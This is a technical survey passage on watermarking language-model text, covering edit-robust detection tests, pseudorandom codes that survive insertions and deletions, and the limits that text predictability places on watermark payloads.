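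The detector does far better in experiments, with a penalty c below 1. It reliably detected watermarked texts of only 35 tokens from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, two models from 2022 and 2023, after random insertions, deletions and substitutions had corrupted 40% to 50% of the tokens. The false positive rate was 1%. Alpaca-7B, a model tuned to follow instructions, gave more predictable answers, and only about a quarter of them were detectable at the same false positive rate, although their median length was around 100 tokens.

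The search is slow, taking time proportional to m · N · k² for each key, or N · k² if a single block covers the whole text. For 300 tokens and a key of 10,000 numbers, that is about 900 million steps, and comparing the result with 999 fresh keys takes almost a trillion. The key must also be long enough that different texts seldom use the same part of it. For T texts of m tokens each, this requires N to be much larger than mT², which is 300 million for a thousand texts of 300 tokens.

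*Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (2026) describes a more recent scheme that restricts the search. It divides the text into blocks, each with its own seed and codeword. For each block, the detector tries all 2s + 1 shifts of up to s symbols in either direction, and accepts a shift if the symbols it reads are within a fixed number of substitutions of the codeword. Each extra shift gives unmarked text another chance to match, but trying them all raises a block's false positive rate by at most a factor of 2s + 1.

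The method handles edits between blocks better than edits inside them. If the editor deletes a symbol in the middle of a 50-symbol block, one shift aligns the first half and another aligns the second. Whichever shift the detector chooses, about 25 symbols are out of place, and with two classes about half of those will be wrong. The code must correct these 12 or so errors in addition to any others. The detector cannot align a block whose net shift is more than s symbols.

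### Finding the scores that survive

Even without alignment problems, a detector can waste the signal that is left. Li and colleagues examined this for the Gumbel-max watermark, a scheme by Scott Aaronson that OpenAI implemented internally. For every token w in the vocabulary, a hash of the key and the preceding h tokens produces a random number U_w between 0 and 1. If the model gives token w the probability P_w, the program picks the token with the highest value of

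log(U_w) / P_w.

Averaged over the random numbers, each token is still chosen with its original probability. The detector recomputes the random number U for each token. These numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text but tend to be high in marked text. The standard test sums −log(1 − U) over all tokens, so a token with U = 0.99 contributes 4.6, compared with an average of 1 in unmarked text.

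Li and colleagues tested this on 400-token texts that OPT-1.3B generated at a low temperature, a setting that makes the model pick its most likely tokens more often. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 87.8% of the unedited texts. Replacing a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms reduced the detection rate to 64.7%. When the editor knew the key and replaced the 5% of tokens that carried the strongest signals, the rate fell to 30.2%.

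The editor with the key does more damage than the one making random replacements because a few tokens with very high scores contribute much of the total. The number of spoiled scores can't explain the difference. With h = 5, the value reported for the experiments, 20 replacements can spoil at most 120 of the 400 scores, and random replacements already spoil about 106.

Adding up the scores is also a poor way to find a weak signal. In predictable text, most tokens reveal almost nothing about the key, because the model would have chosen them anyway. Unlikely tokens reveal much more. If the model picks a token that had a 1% probability, U is typically about 0.993. After editing, a few such values remain among hundreds of uninformative ones, whose random variation can hide them in the sum.

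The alternative that Li and colleagues propose is a truncated goodness-of-fit test, which looks for an excess of high values in any part of the range:

1. The detector converts each number to p = 1 − U, which is evenly spread between 0 and 1 for unmarked text.
2. For each cutoff r, it compares the share of p-values below r with the expected share, which is r itself.
3. It takes the largest excess, measured relative to chance variation, and ignores cutoffs that depend on only the few smallest p-values.
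4. It reports a watermark if this excess is above a threshold set by simulating unmarked text.

For example, about four of the p-values from 400 unmarked tokens should fall below 0.01, with a standard deviation of about two. If 14 do, the excess is about five standard deviations, even if the other 386 values look ordinary.

Li and colleagues also work out when detection is possible. They assume that a share n^(−x) of the n scores survives editing, and that the language model's most likely token has probability 1 − n^(−y) at each step. As n grows, some test can separate marked from unmarked text if 2x + y < 1, and none can if 2x + y > 1. The goodness-of-fit test works whenever 2x + y < 1 and doesn't require knowing x or y. Tests that add up fixed scores work only if x + y < 1/2.

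If 6% of 10,000 tokens have intact scores, x is 0.3. The sum then works only if the model's most likely token has a probability of at most about 84%, whereas the new test works up to about 97.5%. These figures are rough because they ignore constant factors, which the theory doesn't determine. If the surviving share shrinks faster than 1/√n, no test based on these scores works, however unpredictable the text is. This agrees with the calculation for green lists, where the signal is proportional to s√n.

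In the experiments at the lowest temperature, where text was most predictable, the standard tests missed about 60% of unedited 400-token texts, and the best version of the new test missed about 30%. The new test also did better after the 5% edits, especially when the editor had the key. At higher temperatures, it did about as well as Aaronson's sum and sometimes slightly worse.

Li and colleagues also measured the largest share of random edits that each test could withstand, on average over 100 poems. For poems that the model composed itself, the results were:

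| Random edit | Goodness-of-fit test | Aaronson's sum | Sum of log U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 38.9% | 38.6% | 24.7% |
| Insertions | 43.1% | 41.7% | 25.5% |
| Deletions | 42.4% | 41.0% | 26.4% |

The new test gains at most 1.5 percentage points over Aaronson's sum here, so the choice between them hardly matters for random edits. Evenly spaced replacements would erase the whole signal at a rate of 17%, but both tests withstand more than twice that rate when the replacements are random. With h = 5 and 39% random replacements, only about 5% of the scores remain intact, which was enough for detection.

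## Which watermarks provably survive a constant fraction of edits?

A watermark that uses a single green list survives a constant fraction of edits but is easy to discover. The watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which uses a long random key, is harder to discover but has not been proven to survive a constant fraction of insertions and deletions. Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes in 2024 to make watermarks that nobody can find without the key and that provably survive editing.

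### Robust, sound and random-looking

A pseudorandom code consists of three programs for drawing a key, encoding and decoding. Like the watermarks discussed so far, it must be sound and robust to the permitted edits, except with negligible probability. Huang and colleagues also require pseudorandomness, meaning that no polynomial-time program can distinguish codewords from uniformly random strings, even if it can request any number of samples. In the public-key version, this must hold even for people who have the encoding key.

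Pseudorandomness must hold for many codewords together, because a single codeword reveals very little. In an extreme example from Golowich and Moitra, a model outputs uniformly random strings, and the watermark draws one random string as its key and returns it every time. Each output on its own has exactly the right distribution, but two requests return the same string, which exposes the scheme.

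If the codewords that guide a model's choice of tokens look random, no efficient test can distinguish marked text from unmarked text, however many texts it compares. A pseudorandom code is itself a watermark for a model that outputs random bits, so any limit on watermarks of this kind also applies to pseudorandom codes.

### Why the usual remedies give the mark away

In Christ and Gunn's original construction, the key is a collection of small sets of positions. The codeword bits at the positions in each set add up to an even number, apart from some deliberate noise. If an editor flips 10% of the bits, the sum over a set of ten positions is still even about 55% of the time, compared with 50% in unmarked text, and a detector with enough sets can measure the difference. But a single deletion near the start shifts all the later bits, so nearly every sum uses the wrong ones.

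Codes for insertions and deletions usually deal with this by making positions recognizable. Some put long runs of zeros between blocks, and others attach the labels of a synchronization string. Both methods leave the same pattern in every output, so anyone who lines up two marked texts can find it. Using a fresh random string of labels for each text would avoid the repetition, but the decoder would have to recover that string from the edited text. Huang and colleagues point out that encoding the string in the text already requires a pseudorandom code that survives edits.

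Apart from synchronization, the parity checks have another weakness: they must be short, which can let an attacker find them by search. If an editor flips a share p of the bits, the bias of a check on t positions shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2p)ᵗ, so each check can involve only about log n of the codeword's n positions. A codeword of 1,000 bits has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten positions, which is too many to try, but only 166 million sets of three. According to *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, the most robust version of one image watermark used checks on three positions.

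The same paper extends this attack to every design whose codewords contain a random string r and an extra bit f(r) that tends to stay the same when noise hits r. Noise that randomizes a share ρ of the bits multiplies any correlation between f(r) and the parity of t bits by (1 − ρ)ᵗ. Parities of large sets therefore can't keep f(r) stable, so f must be correlated with the parity of some set of at most about log n bits. An attacker can test all such sets and recognize codewords in n^O(log n) steps, whatever f is. This running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Christ and Gunn's code is vulnerable to this attack, as is the first code to survive edits.

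### Symbols that name positions

Golowich and Moitra built that first edit-resistant code in 2024. They used an alphabet large enough for each symbol to represent a position in a binary codeword, so the order of the symbols no longer matters.

In a toy example, the binary codeword is 01101001, which has ones in positions 2, 3, 5 and 8. The encoder writes these numbers in random order, say 5 2 8 3. An editor deletes the 2, inserts a 6 and moves the 8 to the end, which gives 5 6 3 8. The decoder starts with eight zeros and puts a one in every position listed in the text, which gives 00101101. This differs from the original codeword only in positions 2 and 6, because the deletion and the insertion each became one substitution and moving the 8 had no effect. An ordinary binary pseudorandom code for substitutions can handle such errors.

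About half of the n bits in the binary codeword are ones, so the text has about n/2 symbols. Each insertion or deletion flips at most one bit, and Christ and Gunn's binary codes tolerate any fraction of flipped bits below one half. The toy version therefore survives almost n/2 insertions and deletions, or nearly 100% of the text's length. For deletions alone, this matches the upper limit for large alphabets.

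However, the toy version's text doesn't look random, because it never repeats a symbol. If the encoder instead drew symbols at random from only half of the possible names, they would repeat about twice as often as in a random text. The full construction takes extra steps to hide these differences. Golowich and Moitra prove that their reduction works for any constant fraction of substitutions, insertions and deletions.

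The alphabet needs at least as many symbols as the binary codeword has positions, so its size must grow polynomially in the security parameter λ. Golowich and Moitra note that real vocabularies already contain thousands of tokens, and suggest grouping consecutive tokens into larger units if that isn't enough. But then one edit can corrupt a whole group, and an inserted token shifts the boundaries of all later groups. The watermark also needs each token's entropy to be a constant fraction of the maximum, far more than the one bit or so per word in ordinary text.

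The security proof assumes that local weak pseudorandom functions exist. A weak pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs on random inputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key. "Local" means that each output depends on only about log n bits of the input, so there is a fair chance that noise misses all of them. Golowich and Moitra describe their scheme as using one secret key for both encoding and decoding, but Huang and colleagues list it as public-key. The reduction works with any binary pseudorandom code that tolerates substitutions, including Christ and Gunn's, which has a public-key version.

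### Scrambled Reed–Solomon codes

*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, from December 2025, gets by with two symbols. Its security rests on the permuted codes conjecture, which concerns the following way of disguising codewords of length n over q symbols:

1. Draw a secret shuffle of the n positions and, for each position, a secret relabelling of the q symbols. These stay the same for all codewords.
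2. Pick a random codeword, then shuffle and relabel it.
3. Replace each symbol with a random one with some constant probability.

The conjecture is that no polynomial-time program can tell the results from random strings if the code is linear and has a large dual distance. A dual distance of d means that any d − 1 symbols of a random codeword are independent and uniform, so a test has to look at at least d positions together to find any structure.

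Each part of the disguise is necessary in general. Earlier researchers broke the version without noise. Without the shuffle, binary codes are easy to recognize. Relabelling two symbols only adds a secret bit at each position, and adding two samples cancels those bits. The sum is a codeword with roughly twice the noise, which an ordinary decoder can detect.

Without the relabelling, the conjecture fails for Reed–Solomon codes, in which a codeword lists the values of a low-degree polynomial at n points. If an attacker lines up several shuffled codewords, the symbols at each position are the values of several polynomials at the same unknown point. Products of these values are also values of polynomials of fairly low degree, which form a low-dimensional space. A matrix of all products up to some degree therefore has a much lower rank than it would for random symbols, and shuffling its columns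 doesn't change the rank.

The evidence for the conjecture is limited. The conjecture follows from an older one about "permuted puzzles", which cryptographers proposed for a scheme that lets people query a database without revealing what they looked up. For alphabets of fixed size, there is also a proof that a number of samples proportional to log n is almost perfectly uniform. But this proof doesn't cover the Reed–Solomon codes used in the edit-resistant code, because their alphabet grows with n. The conjecture is attractive mainly because nobody knows a quasipolynomial attack on it.

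Pseudorandom codes seem to require some special assumption. The same paper cites two independent results from 2025 showing that these codes cannot be built from public-key encryption or similar general tools used only as black boxes.

The encoder turns disguised Reed–Solomon codewords into bits as follows:

1. It picks a random polynomial of degree at most n^(1/5), computes its n values and disguises them.
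2. It picks 4n^(4/5) positions at random and writes each as a pair in binary: the number of the position, then the disguised symbol. If a position comes up again, it writes a random symbol, because a repeated pair would stand out.
3. It joins the pairs into one long string.

For each pair-length stretch of the received string, the decoder lists all pairs within a few edits of it. It then removes the disguise to get a list of candidate values for each position. Finally, it searches for a low-degree polynomial that agrees with a candidate at enough positions, and reports a watermark if it finds one.

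For n = 1,000,000, a pair has 40 bits. An editor who makes one edit per 400 bits can damage at most a tenth of the pairs, so the decoder could ignore the damaged ones. But pairs grow longer as n increases, and eventually the same rate of editing allows an edit in every pair, so the decoder also needs to search for near matches. The number of pairs that resemble a given stretch grows only as a small power of n, which keeps the lists of candidates short. With lists of up to n^(2/5) candidates, a known algorithm finds the polynomial if the correct value is on the list for n^(4/5) positions, a quarter of the pairs.

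Most pairs contain only a few edits wherever the editor places them, so the guarantee holds even if he has the detection key and unlimited computing power. A provider could publish the key to let anyone check texts without making the mark easier to remove, but anyone with the key could also mark their own texts. There is no public-key version because the encoder uses the secret shuffle and relabellings. Publishing these would undermine the proof of pseudorandomness, which relies on the conjecture.

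According to the theorem, the code survives insertions and deletions of up to 1/400 (0.25%) of its length. But one step of the proof requires an expression to be at most 0.1, and at 1/400 that expression is about 1.2. The proof as written works only up to about 1 edit in 11,000 bits, though a tighter count of the near matches would raise this to about 1 in 1,400. With the given parameters, the proof also applies only to codewords of roughly four million bits or more.

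A watermark built this way tolerates even fewer edits, because places where the model's output differs from the codeword also count as errors. The tolerated fraction is of order α⁷, up to logarithmic factors, where α is proportional to the entropy per binary symbol.

Huang and colleagues call this code zero-bit in their introduction but list it as constant-rate in their comparison table. It is zero-bit by the paper's own definition, because the encoder receives only the key and no message, and the decoder returns only true or false. The paper mentions that its results lead to watermarks with a positive rate, but it doesn't work them out.

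### A random walk that absorbs shifts

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues took a different approach that relies on the same assumptions as codes for substitutions. They use a random map, due to Chakraborty, Goldenberg and Koucký, that turns strings a few edits apart into strings with a small Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where they differ.

The map copies a string using a pointer that starts at the first symbol. At each step, it writes down the symbol under the pointer, then either moves the pointer to the next symbol or leaves it in place, following a random instruction that can differ for 0 and 1. A string of length n becomes one of length 1.5n, with some symbols repeated.

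The string 010011 becomes 100110 when it loses its first symbol and gains a 0 at the end. The two strings differ in four of six positions. If the first instruction is "move on after a 0, stay after a 1", the pointer in the original moves to the second symbol, while the pointer in the edited copy stays on the first. Both pointers are now on the same 1, and they follow the same instructions from here on. With one choice of the later instructions, the results are 011000111 and 111000111, which differ only in the first position.

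If the first instruction had been the opposite, the pointers would have moved further out of step. Whenever they were on different symbols, they would then have moved relative to each other at random until they lined up. A random walk takes about k² steps to cover a distance of k, so k edits turn into roughly k² substitutions. More precisely, the number of substitutions is at most ck² with probability at least 1 − 6/√c.

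The encoder takes a codeword of 1.5n bits from a pseudorandom code for substitutions and looks for a string of n bits that the map would turn into it. Usually no such string exists, because the pointer sometimes stays on one symbol while the codeword has two different bits. In that case the encoder keeps the earlier bit. This changes about a quarter of the codeword, so the code has to tolerate slightly more than 25% substitutions. Each bit of the resulting string comes from a different bit of the codeword, so if the codeword looks random, the string does too. To detect the mark, the detector applies the map to stretches of the received text and runs the substitution code's decoder on the output.

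Since the map succeeds only with constant probability, the full code joins many independent blocks, and the decoder needs to recognize only one of them. A block of n bits can tolerate on the order of √n edits, a fraction of order 1/√n, because these edits become on the order of n substitutions. With the constants in the proof, blocks of 10,000 bits allow about one edit each, or roughly 0.013% of the text. Adding more blocks of the same length doesn't change this fraction, but making the code more secure requires longer blocks, which reduce the fraction towards zero. For a text of total length N, the tolerated fraction is c/N^γ, where the designer can choose any γ between 0 and 1/2.

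Huang and colleagues say that the quadratic loss is inherent in this map. Their proof also requires the edits to be independent of the random instructions. The public key includes those instructions, so the guarantee doesn't cover an editor who uses the key to choose edits.

The underlying codes rely on the assumption that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. In LPN, an attacker sees many random linear equations modulo 2 that share a hidden solution, but a constant fraction of the right-hand sides are wrong. The attacker must distinguish these right-hand sides from random bits. Either LPN must be hard even for programs that run for 2^O(√n) steps, or both LPN and a second problem, planted XOR, must be hard for polynomial-time programs. Planted XOR is the problem of recognizing a random binary matrix in which about log n hidden rows add up to zero.

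### Adding a payload

Huang and colleagues also show how to turn a zero-bit code into one that carries a payload. For each text, the encoder draws a short random seed and stretches it with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random string into a long random-looking one. It uses the result to mask the encoded payload. The decoder needs the seed to remove the mask, so the encoder hides the seed in the text too:

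1. It protects the seed with an ordinary code for substitutions and adds a run of ones, which later helps the decoder to recognize marked text.
2. It represents each 1 in the result by a zero-bit codeword, with a separate key for each position, and each 0 by a random string.
3. It inserts these blocks whole at random places in the masked payload.

The decoder tries each key on every stretch of the text. It records a 1 where it recognizes a codeword and a 0 otherwise. The editor can't tell where the blocks are, so he can't concentrate his edits on them. The code for substitutions can repair the seed even if almost a quarter of the blocks fail. Once the decoder has recovered the seed, it can treat the blocks as insertions. They make up a vanishing share of a long text, so they barely reduce the rate.

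The seed also gives the encoder and decoder a shared synchronization string that changes with every text, so the payload code can label its symbols without showing a repeated pattern. If the alphabet grows with λ, using the zero-bit code of Golowich and Moitra gives a code with rate 1 − ε that survives any fraction of insertions and deletions below ε, for small ε. This matches the Singleton bound. For an alphabet of constant size, Huang and colleagues reach the same rate with their own zero-bit code, but the resulting code tolerates only a vanishing fraction of edits.

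A binary symbol is too small to hold a label, so the encoder divides the payload into short blocks and uses the seed to choose a different random linear code for each one. The decoder can then recognize a block by the code it fits. The binary construction comes arbitrarily close to a rate of 1/2, the limit for linear codes. At a rate of 1/2 − ε, it tolerates a fraction of edits on the order of ε³/log(1/ε), or less if the zero-bit code tolerates less.

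This last result works with any zero-bit binary code that looks uniformly random over the choice of key, as the December 2025 code does. If the permuted codes conjecture holds, combining the two gives a secret-key binary code with a rate near 1/2 that survives a constant fraction of edits. The editor must not know the key, because an editor who could find the blocks that contain the seed could destroy them with few edits.

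### How far the codes are from the ceilings

| Code | Alphabet | Rate | Edits tolerated | Key | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golowich and Moitra | grows with λ | zero-bit | constant fraction | secret; public with a suitable base code | local weak pseudorandom functions, or those of the base code |
| *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* | 2 | zero-bit | constant fraction, stated as 1/400 | secret, but the editor may know it | permuted codes |
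| Huang and colleagues, zero-bit | 2 | zero-bit | vanishing fraction | public or secret | LPN, or LPN and planted XOR |
| Same, with the code of Golowich and Moitra | grows with λ | 1 − ε | any fraction below ε | public | as for the zero-bit code |
| Same, larger constant alphabet | polynomial in 1/ε | 1 − ε | vanishing fraction | public or secret | LPN, or LPN and planted XOR |
| Same, binary | 2 | 1/2 − ε | vanishing fraction | public or secret | LPN, or LPN and planted XOR |
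| Same, with the December 2025 code | 2 | 1/2 − ε | constant fraction | secret | permuted codes |

For binary codes that look random, soundness limits the fraction of insertions and deletions a watermark can survive to a value between 35% and 42%. Even the stated 0.25% is at least 140 times lower. The limits on common subsequences cannot explain this gap, because a simple scheme that uses an enormous search reaches the upper limit.

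The provider gives each text its own random string as a codeword and stores all the strings. The detector compares a received text with every stored string and reports a watermark if any is clearly closer than an unrelated string would be. This works up to the number of edits at which the editor could reach an unrelated string. It requires no unproven assumption and works even if the editor knows the stored strings. But searching through a billion texts of 300 symbols takes about 90 trillion steps. A pseudorandom code must use a single key, and its running time can't depend on how many texts the provider has marked.

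The gap between 0.25% and 35% is therefore computational. Codewords that would survive far more edits exist, but nobody knows how to recognize them efficiently with a fixed key. The growing alphabet in Golowich and Moitra's scheme is also due to computational limits, since the stored strings can be binary.

The codes of Huang and colleagues tolerate only a vanishing fraction of edits because the random walk in their map takes k² steps. This cause is combinatorial and specific to their map, so a map with less distortion would remove the limit without a new assumption. The rate limit of 1/2 for binary codes likewise applies only to linear ones.

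The ceilings and the Singleton bound are combinatorial, so stronger cryptography can't raise them. Public-key binary codes with a payload are still far from their 20.7% ceiling on deletions. Huang and colleagues leave open whether such codes can survive any constant fraction of edits at a constant rate.

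## How does the predictability of text reduce the payload?

The limits so far assume that the sender can transmit any codeword, as a radio transmitter can. A language model has to write sensible text, so it can choose only among the tokens that fit.

### How much a token can hold

The entropy of the next token, in bits, is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to token x. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 99% and one other token the remaining 1%, for an entropy of 0.08 bits. After "On the way home she bought a", sixteen nouns might be equally likely, which makes 4 bits. A watermark could hide four payload bits in the second choice, but it would need about twelve choices like the first to hide a single bit.

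A likely token carries little information about the watermark, however many classes the scheme distinguishes. According to *QuantileMark* (2026), a token with probability p gives the decoder at most log₂(1/p) bits about the watermark symbol it encodes. A token the model would pick at least half the time therefore gives at most one bit.

Over a long text, the limit on the payload per token is the average entropy per token. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Distributional Information Embedding* for watermarks that leave the model's output distribution unchanged and can be decoded with vanishing error. Their best scheme loses log₂(1/α) of these bits per text to keep the false positive rate at α, or about 20 bits for a rate of one in a million. Distorting the model's output can raise the limit while reducing text quality.

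Some texts are too predictable even for a zero-bit watermark. Suppose a model answers a question with exactly the same text 90% of the time. A person could write that text too, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1% may flag it under at most 1% of keys, and it misses at least 89% of the model's answers. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, give the general formula: the detector must miss at least

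Σ max(Q(x) − α, 0)

of the model's outputs, where Q(x) is the probability that the model writes the whole text x. For a payload of k bits, He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, replace α with α/2ᵏ, because all the messages share one allowance for false alarms. With a 24-bit identifier and a false positive rate of 1%, every text that the model writes with a probability above one in 1.7 billion adds to the error.

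### Errors before the first edit

Suppose a scheme sorts tokens into two classes, and the model's next token has an 80% chance of falling into one and a 20% chance of falling into the other. Flipping a fair coin 40% of the time and taking the likelier class the other 60% gives the same odds. Christ and Gunn's method replaces the coin flips with symbols from the codeword, which has no influence on the other 60% of tokens. Half of those tokens disagree with the codeword by chance, so 30% of the symbols are wrong.

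If the less likely class has probability m, the codeword determines the class of a fraction 2m of the tokens, and the error rate is 1/2 − m. When the classes are split 99% to 1%, 49% of the symbols are wrong, so the text carries almost no information about the codeword.

These embedding errors count toward the total that the code can correct. With a secret key, a binary code can survive almost 50% substitutions, so if the model has already caused 30%, an editor needs to add only another 20% to reach that limit. Without a key, the worst-case limit for binary codes is 25%, which this text exceeds before anyone edits it. A decoder may still succeed, because the model doesn't place its errors where they do the most damage.

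### Watermarks for text with one bit per token

The watermark of Golowich and Moitra needs far more entropy per token than ordinary text has. Christ and Gunn designed their method for models that output bits, and for an ordinary vocabulary they suggest writing each token in binary. This takes about 16 bits per token for a vocabulary of 50,000 and raises the required entropy in proportion. Replacing one token then changes a group of bits together, so the bit errors are no longer independent.

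Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, need only a constant fraction of tokens with at least one bit of surprisal, meaning that the model gave them a probability of at most one half. Their zero-bit scheme writes one codeword bit per token:

1. A secret random function assigns 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary.
2. At each step, the program draws two tokens from the model's distribution.
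3. If the two have different bits, it outputs the one that matches the codeword. Otherwise it outputs either one at random.

This leaves the probability of every token unchanged as long as the codeword looks random. If a token has a probability of at most one half, the two draws differ at least half the time, and when they differ, their bits differ half the time. The codeword therefore controls at least a quarter of these tokens. The rest match it by chance half the time, so at least 5/8 of these tokens match. If only half of the tokens in a text are this unpredictable, about 44% of all symbols may be wrong before anyone edits the text.

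The random function stays the same for one codeword and then changes. If it changed at every token, a single deletion would make the decoder apply the wrong function to every later token. But when one function covers a longer stretch, that stretch carries no signal if the model keeps choosing between the same two tokens and the function maps both to the same bit. The scheme therefore writes many codewords with independent functions, and the detector needs to recognize only one.

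What Mazor and colleagues can prove depends on the type of edit:

- **Random substitutions.** The watermark survives any fraction below 50%, under the same assumption about learning parity with noise that Christ and Gunn use. The editor can choose a replacement for each word in advance, such as a synonym, but chance decides which occurrences he replaces.
- **Random deletions.** The watermark also survives any fraction of random deletions below 100%, but only if the embedding errors behave like independent coin flips. Mazor and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because tokens in natural language depend on each other and vary widely in entropy. A binary pseudorandom code that tolerated both adversarial substitutions and a large fraction of random deletions would remove the need for this condition, but nobody has found one.
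- **Adversarial edits.** If the permuted codes conjecture holds, the watermark survives a small constant fraction. When a share δ of all tokens has at least one bit of surprisal, this fraction is of order δ⁴, up to logarithmic factors, so halving δ reduces it about sixteenfold. The unpredictable tokens must make up a constant share of the whole text, since an editor could otherwise concentrate on the few passages that contain them.

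It remains open whether any such watermark can survive a large fraction of adversarial edits, or even a constant fraction under a standard assumption. A large vocabulary does not help if the text is predictable. Suppose the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens. An editor who can replace half of the tokens can produce half of all the sequences the model could have written, and a sound detector can't accept that many. The limit is therefore 50% substitutions, as for a binary code, even if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

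### Capacity when the decoder cannot see the probabilities

The entropy limit assumes that the decoder effectively knows the model's output distribution. Usually it has only the text and the key, without the prompt. In the channel model of Gilani and colleagues, the encoder learns the distribution Q of each token only when the model reaches that token, and the decoder never learns it. They treat successive distributions as independent random draws, which makes the mathematics tractable but isn't true of real text. They also require the watermark to be distortion-free, so that each token keeps its original probability on average over the key. The highest possible rate is then

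C = max I(W; X).

W is the message combined with the key, X is the token the model emits, and the mutual information I(W; X) is the number of bits X provides about W. The maximum is taken over every distribution of W and every rule for choosing X from W and Q that preserves the token probabilities.

In a small example, the vocabulary has three tokens, numbered 1 to 3, and the model always chooses between two of them with equal probability. Every pair is equally likely. The encoder picks the lower-numbered token of the pair to send a 0 and the higher-numbered one to send a 1. Token 1 therefore means that the bit was 0, token 3 means that it was 1, and token 2 could mean either. The decoder can recover the bit two-thirds of the time, so the capacity is 2/3 of a bit per token, although each choice has an entropy of one bit.

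With more tokens, more of them fall between the extremes, and the capacity drops towards 0.2787 bits per token. That is about 84 bits in 300 tokens, compared with 300 bits for a decoder given each pair.

### How ArcMark works and how often it succeeds

ArcMark, the scheme that Gilani and colleagues propose, reaches this capacity for choices between two equally likely tokens. It represents both tokens and codeword symbols as points on a circle:

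1. A hash of the key and the three preceding tokens determines a random order of the vocabulary around the circle, a random rotation, and one column of a random linear code.
2. The encoder combines the message with this column to get a codeword symbol, and rotates the symbol's point to get a target.
3. It shifts probability towards tokens near the target in such a way that every token keeps its original probability on average over the rotations. This is an optimal transport problem, which means finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another.
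4. The decoder recomputes the targets for every possible message and returns the message whose targets are closest to the tokens in the text.

The key material for each position comes from the three preceding tokens, so replacing one token corrupts its own position and the next three. The last step searches every possible message, which means 65,536 messages for a two-byte payload and about 4.3 billion for a four-byte payload.

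Gilani and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each model and measured how often the decoder recovered a two-byte message without errors. To simulate paraphrasing, they translated each sentence into French and back with a probability of up to 30%.

| Tokens | Payload bits per token | Llama3-8B, unedited | Llama3-8B, 30% translated | Qwen3-8B, unedited | Qwen3-8B, 30% translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
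| 50 | 0.32 | 59.8% | 25.7% | 46.6% | 22.1% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 90.3% | 50.7% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| 200 | 0.08 | 97.0% | 79.8% | 91.6% | 73.5% |
| 300 | 0.05 | 97.6% | 90.4% | 93.7% | 83.4% |

Even without editing, the decoder got 6.3% of the messages wrong on Qwen3-8B at 300 tokens. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, gives an estimate of the text's entropy. In the same experiments, unmarked 300-token texts had a perplexity of about 5.4 on Llama3-8B and 3.9 on Qwen3-8B. These values correspond to roughly 2.4 and 2.0 bits per token, or about 730 and 590 bits per text, compared with a payload of only 16 bits.

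Part of this gap arises because the decoder does not have access to the probabilities, and decoding short texts reliably also requires spare capacity. A small share of the texts may also have been too predictable or repetitive, which averages may hide. This would fit the results on Llama3-8B, where accuracy did not improve between 250 and 300 tokens.

A "distortion-free" watermark preserves the token probabilities on average over keys. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleMark*, prove that a watermark cannot carry any payload if it must leave these probabilities unchanged under every key, because the tokens would then be independent of the message. They also sampled the next token 10,000 times for each of ten prompts and found that an observer who knew both distributions could distinguish ArcMark's tokens from unmarked ones with an advantage of 46 to 57 percentage points. Someone who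 can repeat a prompt often enough under the same key can therefore detect an ArcMark payload.

### A payload budget for 300 tokens

The following budget assumes a two-class scheme with a binary codeword and a model that always gives the less likely class a probability of 20%. Such a model flips 30% of the codeword's symbols. A binary channel that independently flips a share e of its symbols carries 1 − H(e) bits per symbol, where H(e) is the binary entropy function. At e = 0.3, that is about 0.12 bits per token, or 36 bits in 300 tokens.

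Suppose an editor then flips 10% of the symbols at random. Some of these flips repair an embedding error, so the total error rate is 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 34%. At that rate, the channel carries about 0.075 bits per token, or between 22 and 23 bits in all. The editor has to replace about 20% of the tokens to flip 10% of the symbols, because a random replacement has an even chance of landing in the same class as the old token.

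| Probability of the less likely class | Entropy of the choice, in bits | Symbols wrong before editing | Bits in 300 tokens | Bits after 10% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0% | 300 | 159 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 10% | 159 | 96 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 30% | 35.6 | 22.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 40% | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 45% | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The payload falls much faster than the entropy. At 20%, the three-byte (24-bit) identifier from the earlier examples fits within the capacity before editing but not after. Capacity is also a limit for very long texts, and chance has a larger effect in a text of only 300 symbols. A standard approximation for short codes suggests that even with the best code of this length, a decoder would misread the identifier about 5% of the time before editing and more than a third of the time after.

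A better embedding could carry more bits. If the likelier class varies at random from token to token, the formula of Gilani and colleagues gives a capacity of 2m, which is 0.4 bits per token here, or 120 bits in total. The key could determine in advance which 40% of the positions follow the codeword, and the decoder would ignore the rest. In real text the probabilities change at every step, so the key can't specify these positions as precisely.

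A watermark can survive fewer insertions and deletions than the error budget suggests. When 30% of the symbols are wrong, text matches the codeword at 70% of positions if it is correctly aligned and at about 50% if it is misaligned. Even a decoder that already knew the codeword would need roughly 13 symbols to choose among three possible shifts. If the editor inserts or deletes a token every ten words, the alignment changes again before the decoder has found it.

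Deriving the key material from the three preceding tokens, as ArcMark does, avoids this problem. But if an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random, only about 66% of the positions stay intact, and the payload drops from 36 bits to 15. If the key material were tied to fixed positions, 29 bits would remain.

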